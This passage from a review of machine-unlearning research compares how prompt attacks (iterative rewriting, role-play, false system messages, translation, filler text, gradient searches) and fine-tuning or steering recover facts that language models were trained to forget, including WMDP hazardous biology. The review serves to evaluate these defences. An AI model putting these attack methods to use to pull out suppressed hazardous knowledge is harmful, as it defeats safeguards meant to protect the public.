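$$1{,}500 + 20 \cdot 80 + 12 \cdot 50 + 8 \cdot 40 + 5 \cdot 40 = 4{,}220$$

prompts. The attacker's instructions depend on the score of the prompt it is revising. After a low score it has to try something completely different, after a middling one it keeps the idea and rephrases it, and after a high one it only polishes the wording.

The attacker sees the hidden answer throughout, but on TOFU it is instructed not to put any part of that answer in the prompt. On WMDP, the program needs no judge because the score is the probability of the correct letter. The search succeeds once that letter is the most probable of the four.

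The table shows the share of questions that leaked. The TOFU results come from 400 questions put to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the WMDP results from 100 biology questions put to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. IDKNLL and IDKDPO train a model to reply "I don't know", the first by ordinary fine-tuning and the second by preference optimization. AltPO (alternate preference optimization) trains it to give a plausible false answer.

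| Method | TOFU, plain | TOFU, 1,000 replies | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, plain | WMDP, 1,000 replies | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% | 21% | 24% | 31% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% | – | – | – |
| IDKNLL | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| IDKDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% | – | – | – |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% | 25% | 44% | 60% |
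| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26% | 51% | 85% |

### Sampling or searching

The columns for 1,000 replies use an existing measure called Leak@K, which draws K random replies to one fixed prompt and counts a success if any of them leaks. This helps show how much the search for wordings adds beyond repeatedly asking the same question.

For SimNPO on TOFU, repeated sampling accounts for most of REBEL's effect. REBEL raised leakage by 58 points, while sampling 1,000 replies to an unrevised prompt raised it by 43. Ten replies brought it to 18.5%. The comparison also favours REBEL, which may use four times as many attempts. With repeated sampling, leakage was still rising, from 41.25% at 500 replies to 45.25% at 1,000, and two more doublings at that pace would take it to about 53%, seven points below REBEL. SimNPO evidently leaves the model with a small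 probability of giving many of the answers, so a user who samples enough replies will eventually get them, though without knowing which replies are true.

For RMU, by contrast, repetition added 1.5 points and REBEL added 16, so nearly all of REBEL's gain came from new wordings. NPO falls in between, with repetition accounting for a little under half of the gain.

Revising prompts from round to round seems to matter less than the number of wordings tried. In a test of SimNPO on the 5% split of TOFU, the model leaked 47.5% of the answers under a schedule with a large first round and few later ones, and 51% under one with many small rounds. Rybak and colleagues found that most successes came in the early rounds.

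### How much of REBEL's success is recall

REBEL's prompts may contain clues to the answer, and thousands of attempts give the attacker many chances to include one. Rybak and colleagues print three successful TOFU prompts in their main set of examples:

- The fictitious author Behrouz Rohani writes in the Star Wars genre. The successful prompt asks which "universe" the author's books belong to, where the original question asked for a genre.
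- Rajeev Majumdar's novels have a South Asian setting, which the name alone suggests. The successful prompt asks for a geographical area.
- Nikolai Abilov identifies as LGBTQ+. The successful prompt asks how Abilov explores "his identity and the challenges faced within his community".

A model that had never read about these authors could plausibly guess all three answers. The experiments can't rule out that most of REBEL's successes are guesses, because neither the main text nor the appendices include a control model. Running the same search on TOFU's control model would settle the question.

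The differences between methods don't answer this question either. All the models faced the same attacker, but some can still write better than others. In the examples, the GradDiff model responded to plain questions with blank lines, the RMU model with random letters, and the IDKNLL model with a polite refusal. A model must still be able to write an answer to turn a clue into a correct guess.

The WMDP figures are weaker evidence. The instructions for these questions don't forbid the attacker from revealing the answer, and even direct it to add keywords unique to the right option or write a scenario that makes the strongest wrong option impossible. In two of the three successful examples, the reworded question has a different meaning, so choosing the correct letter doesn't show that the model retained the information needed to answer the original. Diamant and colleagues excluded PAIR from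 their results because of subtler hints than these. IDKNLL's 93% and UNDIAL's 85% may mainly show that these models can still use hints.

The low WMDP scores are also hard to interpret. Rybak and colleagues report the probabilities that the SimNPO model gives each answer letter on two unrelated questions. They are almost identical, with B at 0.85 and 0.82, D at 0.11 and 0.14, and A and C near zero. The model seems to answer B whatever the question. Its 33% under REBEL would then reflect how hard it is to shift a fixed preference for one letter, which has little to do with biology.

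REBEL can also miss knowledge that a model retains. On TOFU, the IDKNLL model still gave the true answers an average probability of 0.55 when the evaluation program fed them in token by token. REBEL extracted only 22% of them. The strict judge may account for some of the difference, but a low REBEL score doesn't prove that a model has forgotten.

Some prompt attacks, such as FocusOnKey from *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), give no new clues to the answer because they only repeat words already in the question. FocusOnKey is based on the idea that an unlearned model answers wrongly because it no longer focuses on the important words of the question, or focuses on the wrong ones. In the published examples, emphasising the right words restored the forgotten answers. In one case with Llama-2-7B, the attack also had to emphasise the question word "which".

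### Eight kinds of English prompt

Gupta and colleagues compared eight kinds of attack on unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the smallest TOFU split, which has 40 questions about two forgotten authors. Some prompts give the model a role without restrictions, claim an academic purpose, or imitate a system message that switches off the filters. Others set up a hypothetical world, ask for a summary of possible answers, or present the question as an encyclopedia entry to complete. The direct prompts do little more than ask the question. When an attack fails, another language model rewrites the prompt and tries again, as in REBEL.

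| Attack | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Claim of authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| False system message | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Direct | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Hypothetical | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
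| Structured reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that information that seems forgotten under plain questions remains highly recoverable under adversarial prompts. The two strongest kinds, claims of authority and false system messages, average 87%, close to the 87.5% of the model that had unlearned nothing. But the direct prompts already average 80%, and the difference of about three questions out of 40 could easily be due to chance.

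The labels are also imprecise. Gupta and colleagues print ten prompts from their manual audit. The one labelled structured reasoning only asks for a neutral summary, and the one labelled hypothetical also tells the model that it is in developer mode. Some of the attacks probably combine attack types, since the attacker rewrites failed prompts.

The audit did recover some facts that were still in the weights. An NPO model reproduced word for word the training sentence about how Nikolai Abilov's parents influenced his writing. An AltPO model stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize that would be hard to guess from the author's name.

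But the judge's scores can't show how common such recoveries are. The judge gave 0.74 to a reply that named the wrong occupations for both of Al-Kuwaiti's parents, and only 0.41 to one that repeated a training sentence exactly. Raising the low threshold of 0.2 wouldn't help much, because no threshold classifies more than eight of the ten audited replies correctly. The retries make the problem worse, because each one is another chance for a wrong reply to score above 0.2.

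Easy guesses, such as an author's sex or birthplace, probably inflate all the figures but can't fully explain them. If the same few guessable questions produced most of the high scores, the scores for different methods would be strongly correlated. Their correlations are weak, from −0.02 to 0.29. Either each method leaves different facts exposed, or the judge's scores are mostly noise.

### Why RMU looks strong in one study and weak in the other

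REBEL recovers 16.5% of the answers from RMU on TOFU, the second-lowest among seven methods. Gupta and colleagues report 84.3% for RMU, the highest of four methods. The studies differ in ways that could explain the gap.

The first is how much the model had to forget. Rybak and colleagues removed 20 authors from a model with one billion parameters, and their RMU model answered a plain question with random letters. Gupta and colleagues removed two authors from a model three times as large, and their RMU model wrote fluent replies, such as one describing Nikolai Abilov as an author of programming manuals. Unlike random letters, which no judge would count as a leak, a fluent reply can at least share words with the true answer.

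The judges probably account for much of the rest. Gupta and colleagues audited three RMU replies, which scored 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214, all within 0.015 of the threshold. The first two are the false claims about programming, and the judge counted one of them as a leak. The third says only that Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity, which the question had already stated, shows in his diverse characters. None reveals a fact that a reader couldn't have guessed. If many of the 320 RMU replies are like these, a slightly higher threshold would greatly reduce the 84.3%. RMU's 95% on completion prompts also suggests that the judges overcount leaks, because it exceeds the average of a model that still has all the knowledge.

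This RMU model may also have actually forgotten less than the other three, since it has the lowest forget quality on all three TOFU splits. Scoring the same 320 replies with the stricter judge would show how much of the 84.3% is due to the threshold, without new attacks.

### Indirect questions

An attacker who can't get a fact directly may still get something that follows from it. Someone who wants to know Carmen Montenegro's genre could ask whether Montenegro's novels are usually set in the past or the future. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from such questions, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. In one example, the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question is on which continent he held citizenship, with no mention of France.

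They use six forms of reasoning. Applied to Montenegro, invented examples would be:

- **Chain:** Does Montenegro's genre deal with the past or the future?
- **Rule:** A prize is open to all authors of historical fiction. Can Montenegro enter?
- **Alias:** What genre does the author write in, under a pen name?
- **Intersection:** What do Montenegro and another historical novelist have in common?
- **Elimination:** Montenegro writes in one of three genres, and it isn't either of the first two. Which is it?
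- **Negation:** A festival excludes historical novelists. Can Montenegro be on its programme?

GPT-4o wrote the real questions from pairs of facts. A second model split each question into steps to check that it needed both facts, and a third checked that it had only one answer.

Qian and colleagues measure the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

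They call this forget quality, but it is unrelated to the p-value of the same name in TOFU. The table gives their results for three methods and four kinds of question. Low numbers mean much of the knowledge is still available.

| Model | Method | Direct | Chain | Negation | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 33.3% |
| | NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
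| | RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 10.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 29.3% | 24.1% | 84.0% | 7.4% |
| | NPO | 28.4% | 25.3% | 51.9% | 4.7% |
| | RMU | 17.7% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Gradient ascent | 17.6% | 34.1% | 55.5% | 17.6% |
| | NPO | 58.9% | 65.9% | 41.8% | 15.9% |
| | RMU | 50.7% | 49.4% | 33.6% | 29.5% |

Chained questions, the usual kind in earlier tests, did not reliably get around unlearning. In five of the nine rows, the models lost more accuracy on them than on direct questions. This makes sense, because a model that can't retrieve the country can't name the continent either, unless it fails to retrieve the country only when asked for it directly.

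Elimination looks like a much better attack, but its results probably overstate the leak. NPO removed 72% of Llama's accuracy on direct questions but only 31% on elimination questions, and the gap on Qwen3-32B is even larger. However, if a question lists the candidates and rules out all except one, anyone can answer it without knowing the fact, and unlearning shouldn't remove that ability. The two automatic checks don't catch this because neither tests whether a model without the fact would fail.

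RMU removed only 22% of Llama's accuracy on direct questions and 18% of Qwen3-14B's. These models had unlearned little that an attack could bring back, so their results in the table are weak evidence about robustness.

The form of a question can also change a score for reasons unrelated to forgetting. With another method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, Llama's accuracy on rule questions rose by 55% after unlearning. An increase that large is possible only if the original model got less than two thirds of these questions right, although Qian and colleagues describe the original models as scoring above 80% across their benchmarks. If a model already had trouble with this form, any further training that changes how it answers may improve its score. Testing the same six forms on questions about TOFU's fictitious authors would allow a comparison with a control model.

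## Asking in another language

Translation changes the words of a question but keeps its meaning. Most unlearning methods train on text in one language, usually English. A model that no longer answers an English question about what Carmen Montenegro writes might still answer the same question in Spanish, and the attacker needs only a free translation program. Jang and colleagues used a different attack, which put Hindi filler before the question but left the question itself in English.

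### How the test works

The experimenter teaches a model invented or very recent facts in one or more languages, makes it unlearn some of them in one language, and asks about them in the others. A bad translation can make the model seem to have forgotten a fact, so the translations need checking. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* that if "which city" is translated as "where", a country would also be a correct answer. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) translated each question back into English, had a language model compare the result with the original, and revised the translation until a human annotator accepted it.

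They also left people's names in English. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) let the program translate the names too, so one of their French questions is about "Basil Mahfouz Al-Koweïtien". If the model doesn't connect the new spelling with the person in its training data, it will seem to have forgotten him.

The scorer must handle several languages, including replies in the wrong language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a multilingual model to check whether the reply and the reference answer imply each other, and native speakers checked 50 of its verdicts in each language. Farashah and colleagues measure the probability per token that the model being tested gives to the right answer, without scoring replies.

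The test also needs the original model's score in each language. Xiang and colleagues taught TOFU to Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual open model, in English only. The model then scored 93 out of 100 on the English questions, but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. After they unlearned two authors in English, the scores on those authors fell to 3 in English, 10 in Chinese, 6 in Russian and Turkish, and 4 in German. The model could hardly answer in the other four languages before unlearning, so its low scores there afterwards are weak evidence that the unlearning carried over. Asking in Chinese, the best choice for an attacker, recovered only 7 of the 90 points lost in English.

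With a control model's score as well, a tester can calculate how much of the knowledge is left in a language $q$:

$$\text{share left}_q = \frac{\text{unlearned}_q - \text{control}_q}{\text{original}_q - \text{control}_q}$$

Each term is a model's score on the forgotten questions in that language.

### Replies in the wrong language

*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, October 2025) shows how badly the scoring can go wrong. The researchers invented 40 people with seven facts each and trained two models on these facts in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. The models were the mostly English Llama 2 and the strongly multilingual Qwen2. The researchers then used gradient ascent and GradDiff to unlearn some of the people in English only.

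Qwen2 had started answering almost everything in Chinese. Measured by word overlap, it therefore appeared to have forgotten these people perfectly in every language except Chinese, where it scored 0.64. Its scores for the people it should have remembered were also close to zero outside Chinese. The N-Mix score measures this language switching by splitting each reply into short overlapping fragments and counting the share in a different language from the question. Qwen2 scored 100 out of 100 for English, German and Russian questions and 96 for Korean ones, while Llama 2 stayed below 1.

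When ChatGPT compared the answers by meaning instead of wording, the GradDiff version of Qwen2 still got 50% of the forgotten facts and 92% of the retained ones right, averaged over the five languages. There were probably only 14 questions per language about forgotten facts, because all the scores on them are multiples of one fourteenth. Some of the facts are also easy to guess, since the data contain only two genders, three religions and three levels of education. Someone who knew the possible values but nothing about the people would get about 20% right, so 50% still points to real knowledge.

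Gradient ascent makes the English answer less likely, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model that has also memorised the Chinese version can satisfy the loss by switching to Chinese. This resembles the squeezing effect, in which probability moves from the trained answer to its paraphrases. The switching disappeared when they taught Qwen2 the facts only in English, and also when they unlearned in all five languages at once, which supports their explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because GradDiff also trains the model to give English answers about the retained people, and the model answered those questions in Chinese too.

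### How far forgetting spreads

Farashah and colleagues trained the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B on TOFU in ten languages, then had it unlearn two of the dataset's authors, using one language at a time. They compared GradDiff, NPO and GradDiff-KL, which adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The table gives the probability per token of the right answers about the forgotten authors after unlearning in English. The control model was never trained on those authors.

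| Question language | Original | Control | GradDiff | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Hebrew | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
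| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly limited to the language used for unlearning. That is true of Hindi, but GradDiff also removed most of the knowledge in French, Indonesian and Korean. By the formula above, the average share of knowledge left in the nine other languages is 48% for GradDiff, 37% for GradDiff-KL and 83% for NPO.

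NPO looks by far the weakest against translation, but it had also unlearned less in English. Its models still gave the answers meant to be forgotten a probability of 0.25 in English, above the control's 0.09, while GradDiff lowered it to zero. GradDiff also did more damage, lowering the probability of correct English answers about retained authors from 0.98 to 0.74, compared with 0.96 for NPO. A fair comparison would stop each method at the same English score before testing the other languages.

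Unlearning in one language removes somewhat more knowledge from related languages than from unrelated ones. The correlation between grammatical distance and remaining knowledge is 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method, so distance accounts for about an eighth to a sixth of the variation. Korean, which is unrelated to English, lost almost as much as French. Forgetting can also transfer unequally between two languages. With GradDiff-KL, unlearning in Russian cut the English probability to a fifth of its original value, while unlearning in English cut the Russian probability to nearly two fifths.

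Xiang and colleagues see stronger transfer between languages that share a family or a script, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. Their clearest result comes from a model that learned the facts only in Turkish. It could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. A language can therefore give access to a model's knowledge even when the model answers few questions in it.

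In one example from Farashah and colleagues, a model that underwent GradDiff unlearning in English invents a prize when asked in English what award Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won, but correctly names the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. The French answer could be leaked knowledge or a guess, since the Prix Goncourt is the best-known literary prize in France and so an obvious answer to a French question about a writer's awards. The control model's reply to the same French question would show how obvious that guess is.

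Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, used TOFU's larger 10% split in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. They tested gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and several other methods on models from the Llama, Mistral and Aya families. Only their own method, UNLEARN, reached their forget-quality threshold of 0.1 in a language other than the one used for unlearning. UNLEARN finds and removes the directions in the weights that store the unwanted facts.

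The other methods' failures provide little evidence about translation, because these methods missed the threshold on the multilingual models in English too. Gradient ascent also left these models with a usefulness of zero. The results for UNLEARN are more informative and suggest that script matters. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed on Hindi questions in Latin letters (forget quality 0.17) but failed on the same questions in Hindi script (0.04).

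### Gone in one language, alive in another

Average scores for each language can't show whether a particular fact has disappeared everywhere. If a model gets half of the questions right in English and half in Spanish, they may be the same half or opposite halves, and in the second case an attacker who uses both languages gets everything. In their 2026 paper, Hwang and colleagues propose the Knowledge Persistence Score to measure this. For a first language $l_1$ and a second language $l_2$, they calculate

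$$ps(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{forget-set facts wrong in } l_1 \text{ and right in } l_2}{\text{forget-set facts wrong in } l_1}$$

and average the result over all the second languages. Suppose a model gets 30 questions about Carmen Montenegro and another author wrong in English, and 3 of those right in Spanish. Then $ps$ is 0.10. To decide what is right, they translate the replies into English and have GPT-4o-mini compare the meanings.

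In one study, researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 19 facts about each of 200 invented people in eight languages, then unlearned some of the people in all eight at once. They kept two more languages, Spanish and Afrikaans, for testing only. When they unlearned 1% of the data, the score, which they report only for NPO, averaged 0.15 among the eight training languages and 0.10 for the two held-out ones. The averages were 0.37 and 0.12 at 3%, and 0.31 and 0.15 at 5%. So even after unlearning in eight languages at once, many facts were gone in one language but still available in another.

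Scores were lowest when English was the first language. When the model got a fact wrong in English, it got it right in another training language 7% of the time with the smallest forget set and 17% with the two larger ones. These figures are averages for trying one second language. An attacker can try all seven, and if different languages preserve different facts, the total share of facts recovered could be several times higher.

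Even a model that had never seen these people would score above zero, because it would sometimes guess right in the second language. The low figures for Spanish and Afrikaans are particularly hard to interpret because the model never learned the facts in those languages. Its accuracy in them before unlearning would show how much accuracy unlearning could have removed.

### When forgetting spreads too far

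Shao and colleagues ask whether unlearning removes only what it should. They want a fact to become unavailable in every language for some requests, such as removing private data, and in only one language for others. Their benchmark, CLLPU, from September 2026, uses events from after the release of Llama 3.1. It pairs each fact to forget with a similar one to keep, such as facts about Hurricane Helene and Hurricane Milton. It has 800 such pairs in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Thai.

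They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the facts in all ten languages, then made it unlearn them in one language at a time. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the right answer when the aim was to forget the facts in every language. The retrained model learned only the facts meant to be kept.

| Model | Forgotten facts, language of unlearning | Forgotten facts, other languages | Kept facts, language of unlearning | Kept facts, other languages |
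|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% | 70% |
| Retrained | 7.4% | 7.4% | 70% | 70% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |
| GradDiff | 2.0% | 5.5% | 14% | 10% |
| NPO | 0.6% | 3.3% | 68% | 28% |
| SimNPO | 3.1% | 6.5% | 73% | 32% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting is incomplete, because every method scores higher in the other languages than in the language of unlearning. But the retrained model, which never saw the facts, gets 7.4% right, and no method exceeds that in the other languages. This suggests that, on average, translation recovered nothing beyond what guessing can explain.

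However, averages can hide pairs of languages where unlearning in one carries over poorly to the other. After GradDiff unlearning in Bengali, answers to English questions still had a word overlap of 0.52 with the correct answers, compared with an average of 0.21 for the retrained model. After unlearning in English, the overlap for Bengali questions was 0.009.

The low leak rates also came with large losses of other knowledge and reading ability. After NPO, the model kept almost all the neighbouring facts in the language of unlearning but lost more than half of them in other languages. Its accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, fell from 81% to 57%. When the aim was to forget in one language only, NPO still reduced exact answers in the other languages from 76% to 5%.

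So NPO leaves 83% of the knowledge in other languages in one experiment and none in the other. The most likely reason is that the unlearning differed in strength. Farashah and colleagues removed two authors and hardly affected the rest, while Shao and colleagues removed far more and badly damaged the neighbouring facts. The two experiments also used different measures, the probability of the right answer in the first and freely written answers in the second.

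An attacker can also ask in one language and request the reply in another. Before unlearning, Xiang and colleagues put German questions to the model that had learned TOFU in English, and asking for English replies raised its score by 61 points. When Shao and colleagues forced their unlearned models to switch languages, average word overlap fell from 0.066 to 0.024. These results are compatible because Xiang's model had learned the facts only in English and couldn't express them in German, while Shao's models had learned them in all ten languages, so switching didn't help. This attack probably works best when the attacker knows which language the model learned the fact in.

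### Where unlearning acts in the model

Xiang and colleagues propose an explanation for the partial transfer. Multilingual models seem to convert a question into a representation that different languages largely share, work out the answer there, and put it into words in the last layers. To see where unlearning acts, they gave the model the same question in two languages and compared its activations at each layer. After unlearning, the two versions were about as similar as before in the early and middle layers, and their similarity changed only in the later layers. If the facts are stored in the shared representation and unlearning mainly stops the model from putting them into words, it can affect several languages without removing the facts.

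The evidence for the location is only suggestive. Activations in these models look similar even for unrelated questions, so the measure is imprecise. In a second analysis, the activations for Chinese questions before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10 of 28, which is earlier than the explanation suggests. Lizzo and Heck also found a component shared across languages, but in the weights. Removing it with UNLEARN made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

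Xiang and colleagues then tried to cancel the block directly. They took the model from before unlearning, made it forget some other authors, and recorded how its activations on English questions changed. The average change at a layer, scaled to length one, gives a steering vector $g$. They subtracted it from the activations $h$ of the original unlearned model while it was answering:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\|h\|\,g$$

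The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Applying it at three consecutive layers restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. A vector from English questions also worked in the other languages, while random vectors of the same length had much less effect.

This is a tampering attack, but it helps show what a prompt attack could find. The vector came from other authors, so it can't have contained the forgotten answers. Unlearning had therefore suppressed whatever knowledge the vector restored, without removing it from the model. The half that stayed missing in Qwen may be gone, or a single direction may be too crude to bring it back.

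Two details make the result less general. The main experiments used direct preference optimization to train the model to reply "I don't know". This is close to teaching a refusal, so it is less surprising that one direction could undo it, though Xiang and colleagues report the same pattern for gradient ascent and NPO. They also used the forgotten questions to choose the strength and the number of layers, so the figures describe a best case for the attacker.

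The same English-unlearned Qwen model still had much of its knowledge, but it scored only 4 to 10 on translated questions. Translation is therefore a weak test for models that learned a fact in one language. A leak proves that the knowledge survived, but finding no leak is very little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### The 2.95% leak rate

The most reassuring result on translation comes from Gupta and colleagues. They asked NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO models their 40 TOFU questions in German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and measured a leak rate of 2.95%. If each model answered each question once in each language, that is 33 leaks in 1,120 replies.

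The lower leak rate in the seven other languages is unlikely to show forgetting. The models learned and unlearned the facts in English, so they should have forgotten most in English, yet direct English prompts leaked 80% of the time by the same judge.

More likely, the models could not answer in those languages even before unlearning. Gupta and colleagues give no multilingual score for the original model to compare with the 2.95%. The Qwen model that learned TOFU in English scored 10 to 15 in other languages without any unlearning, and the model Gupta and colleagues used is less than half its size. The four methods also have almost the same leak rate, as one would expect if the rate depended mainly on their shared starting model rather than on unlearning.

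The scoring could produce the same result. The judge's scores follow word overlap very closely in English, so the judge could miss most correct replies in Japanese or Arabic, just as word overlap missed Qwen2's Chinese replies. Running the same questions on the original model would test both explanations. If the original model also leaks about 3%, the figure is not evidence about unlearning.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

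Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO are the best-tested methods across languages. Only Shao and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues test SimNPO. The only result for RMU and AltPO is the 2.95% figure, and none of these studies includes ELM, circuit breaking or adversarially trained unlearning. All of the studies use facts that the experimenters had recently taught the model, and none translates WMDP, which covers knowledge from the model's original training.

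Gradient ascent and NPO don't clearly differ in how much they leak under translation. In CLLPU, both stay below the retrained model's score in other languages. They differ much more in the damage they do: gradient ascent destroys nearly all the neighbouring facts, while NPO keeps 28% of them. Hwang and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 using a score for how well a method separates forgotten facts from retained ones, where 0.5 is chance. With 1% of the data unlearned, gradient ascent scored 0.70 and NPO 0.91 in the eight training languages. In Spanish and Afrikaans, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.66.

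Translation could plausibly either fail or succeed against RMU. RMU changes early layers, where the activations for different languages may already be similar, so a virology question in French could trigger its noise as reliably as one in English. But RMU was trained on English documents, and if it relies on English words, a translated question would not trigger the noise. Testing this would require an RMU version of a strongly multilingual model and a translation of WMDP on which the original model scores well above 25% in every language.

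## How much prompts recover compared with fine-tuning

Xiang and colleagues recovered almost nothing by translating questions for the Qwen model that had unlearned in English, but a small change to the model's activations restored half of what it had lost. The most common tampering attack is to fine-tune the unlearned model on some text and then ask it the forgotten questions. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a consistent finding that fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, or merely on related text, can restore much of the lost knowledge. A tester has to run both kinds of attack on the same models to measure how much less prompts recover than fine-tuning.

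### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues compared prompt attacks with fine-tuning in 65 models, all made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology and saved each model at eight evenly spaced points during training, which gave 64 models. They then added a published TAR model.

Two of their five prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradient searches. BEAST builds its string without gradients, from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The other two are a version of PAIR and a hand-written introduction that presents the questions as an expert-checked answer key.

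The six tampering attacks change the model itself. Two add an optimized shift while the model processes the introduction to the test, one to the input vectors and the other to the activations at layer 5. A third deletes the 15% of weights that matter least. The remaining three fine-tune the model. One updates all the weights. Another uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The last uses LoRA on ordinary Wikipedia text.

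Che and colleagues developed most of the prompt attacks on held-out questions in the same format as the test, which gave these attacks an advantage over fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, they used only passages of text, mostly from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set or its harmless retain set.

The table shows the best version of each method, judged by the unlearning score. The recovered fractions are relative to the original model's 70%.

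| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompts | Recovered by tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | – | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
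| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Prompts recovered between 2% and 30% of the lost accuracy, while tampering recovered at least 70% for every method except TAR, whose model can hardly write. Recoveries of 2% to 5% amount to only one or two points of accuracy and may be noise.

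GradDiff's model can also hardly write, yet tampering raised its score from 25% to 67%. The knowledge had evidently survived in a model too damaged to use it, and tampering worked partly by repairing the damage. Such repair can't explain the gap between prompts and tampering for RR and PB&J, whose models write about as well as the original. Prompts recovered 5% from RR and 3% from PB&J, while tampering recovered 91% and 85%.

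Che and colleagues also found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one using LoRA and one updating all the weights, matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of their 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then contributed a prompt attack that the researchers defending the models could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models and did worse on the other five. These counts are weaker evidence than 65 separate trials would be, because models saved at different points of the same training run resemble each other.

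### One step of training

According to Che and colleagues, 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples can undo the unlearning. This doesn't fully match their list of settings, in which four of the nine fine-tuning runs used 400 examples and 25 to 50 steps. In the smallest run, a single step on 64 passages from the harmless retain set raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points, over half of what each had lost.

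One training step may be enough because unlearning also damages the model's knowledge of harmless biology, as Diamant and colleagues' questions on neighbouring topics showed. The damaged model probably predicts ordinary biology papers badly too, so training on them directly counteracts whatever is suppressing the subject. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why text without the forgotten facts works so well.

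### Stronger prompts narrow the gap

The prompt scores in this comparison are probably too low. The gradient searches ran for only 10 to 50 steps, whereas Li and colleagues ran theirs for 2,500. Che and colleagues also tried strings found on one model against the others. They generally report an average for each gradient search, which understates what the best single string could do, and they didn't adapt any of the prompt attacks to a particular unlearning method.

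Later work on ELM suggests that these attacks understated how much prompts can recover. The best of the five attacks raised ELM's score by 14 points. Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler, which needs no search, added 22 points on an ELM version of the same base model, though perhaps not the same checkpoint.

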